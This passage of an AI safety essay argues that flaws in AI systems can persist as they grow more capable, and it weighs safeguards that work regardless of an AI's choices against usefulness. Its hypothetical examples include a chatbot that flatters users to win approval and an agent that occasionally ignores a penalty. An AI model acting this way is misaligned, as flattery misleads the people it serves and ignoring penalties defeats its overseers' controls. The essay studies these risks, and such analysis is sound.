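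A locked medicine cabinet would protect the residents whether the attendant lapsed, misjudged a dose or had come to want something else. Like the glass case in the museum, it works regardless of how the attendant makes its choices. But an attendant that can't open the cabinet can't bring anyone their medicine. This is the kind of conflict between safety and usefulness that Minai has in mind.

### Will the defects go away?

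A defender of the ideal starting point can reply that these defects are temporary. Lapses and false beliefs reduce a system's reward, so further training should remove them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, a result Minai also cites. Engineers who prepare for defective systems may then be unready for a capable system that pursues a bad aim without lapses.

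This has some force, but greater ability does not remove every weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) criticises the similar assumption that AI systems will naturally become harder to attack as they grow more capable. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which is far better than any human at its games, turned out to be highly vulnerable to opponents who set out to exploit them. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but a system can still improve on average while keeping a flaw that ordinary use rarely exposes. Training mainly corrects mistakes that lower reward, and a flaw that seldom appears during training lowers it very little.

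More experience will not necessarily correct a false belief either. The chatbot that flatters people gets approval 60% of the time, and as long as it only flatters them, it will never get evidence that correcting them would get more approval. Developers could make it try both, but they would first have to notice the problem.

People also use a system more as it becomes more reliable. Suppose the agent that ignored the penalty one time in ten improves to one time in a hundred, and its owners then give it 500 opportunities instead of 50. The chance that it will ignore the penalty at least once is 99.3%, almost the same as before. The agent would have to ignore the penalty about once in 10,000 times for that chance to fall to 5%.
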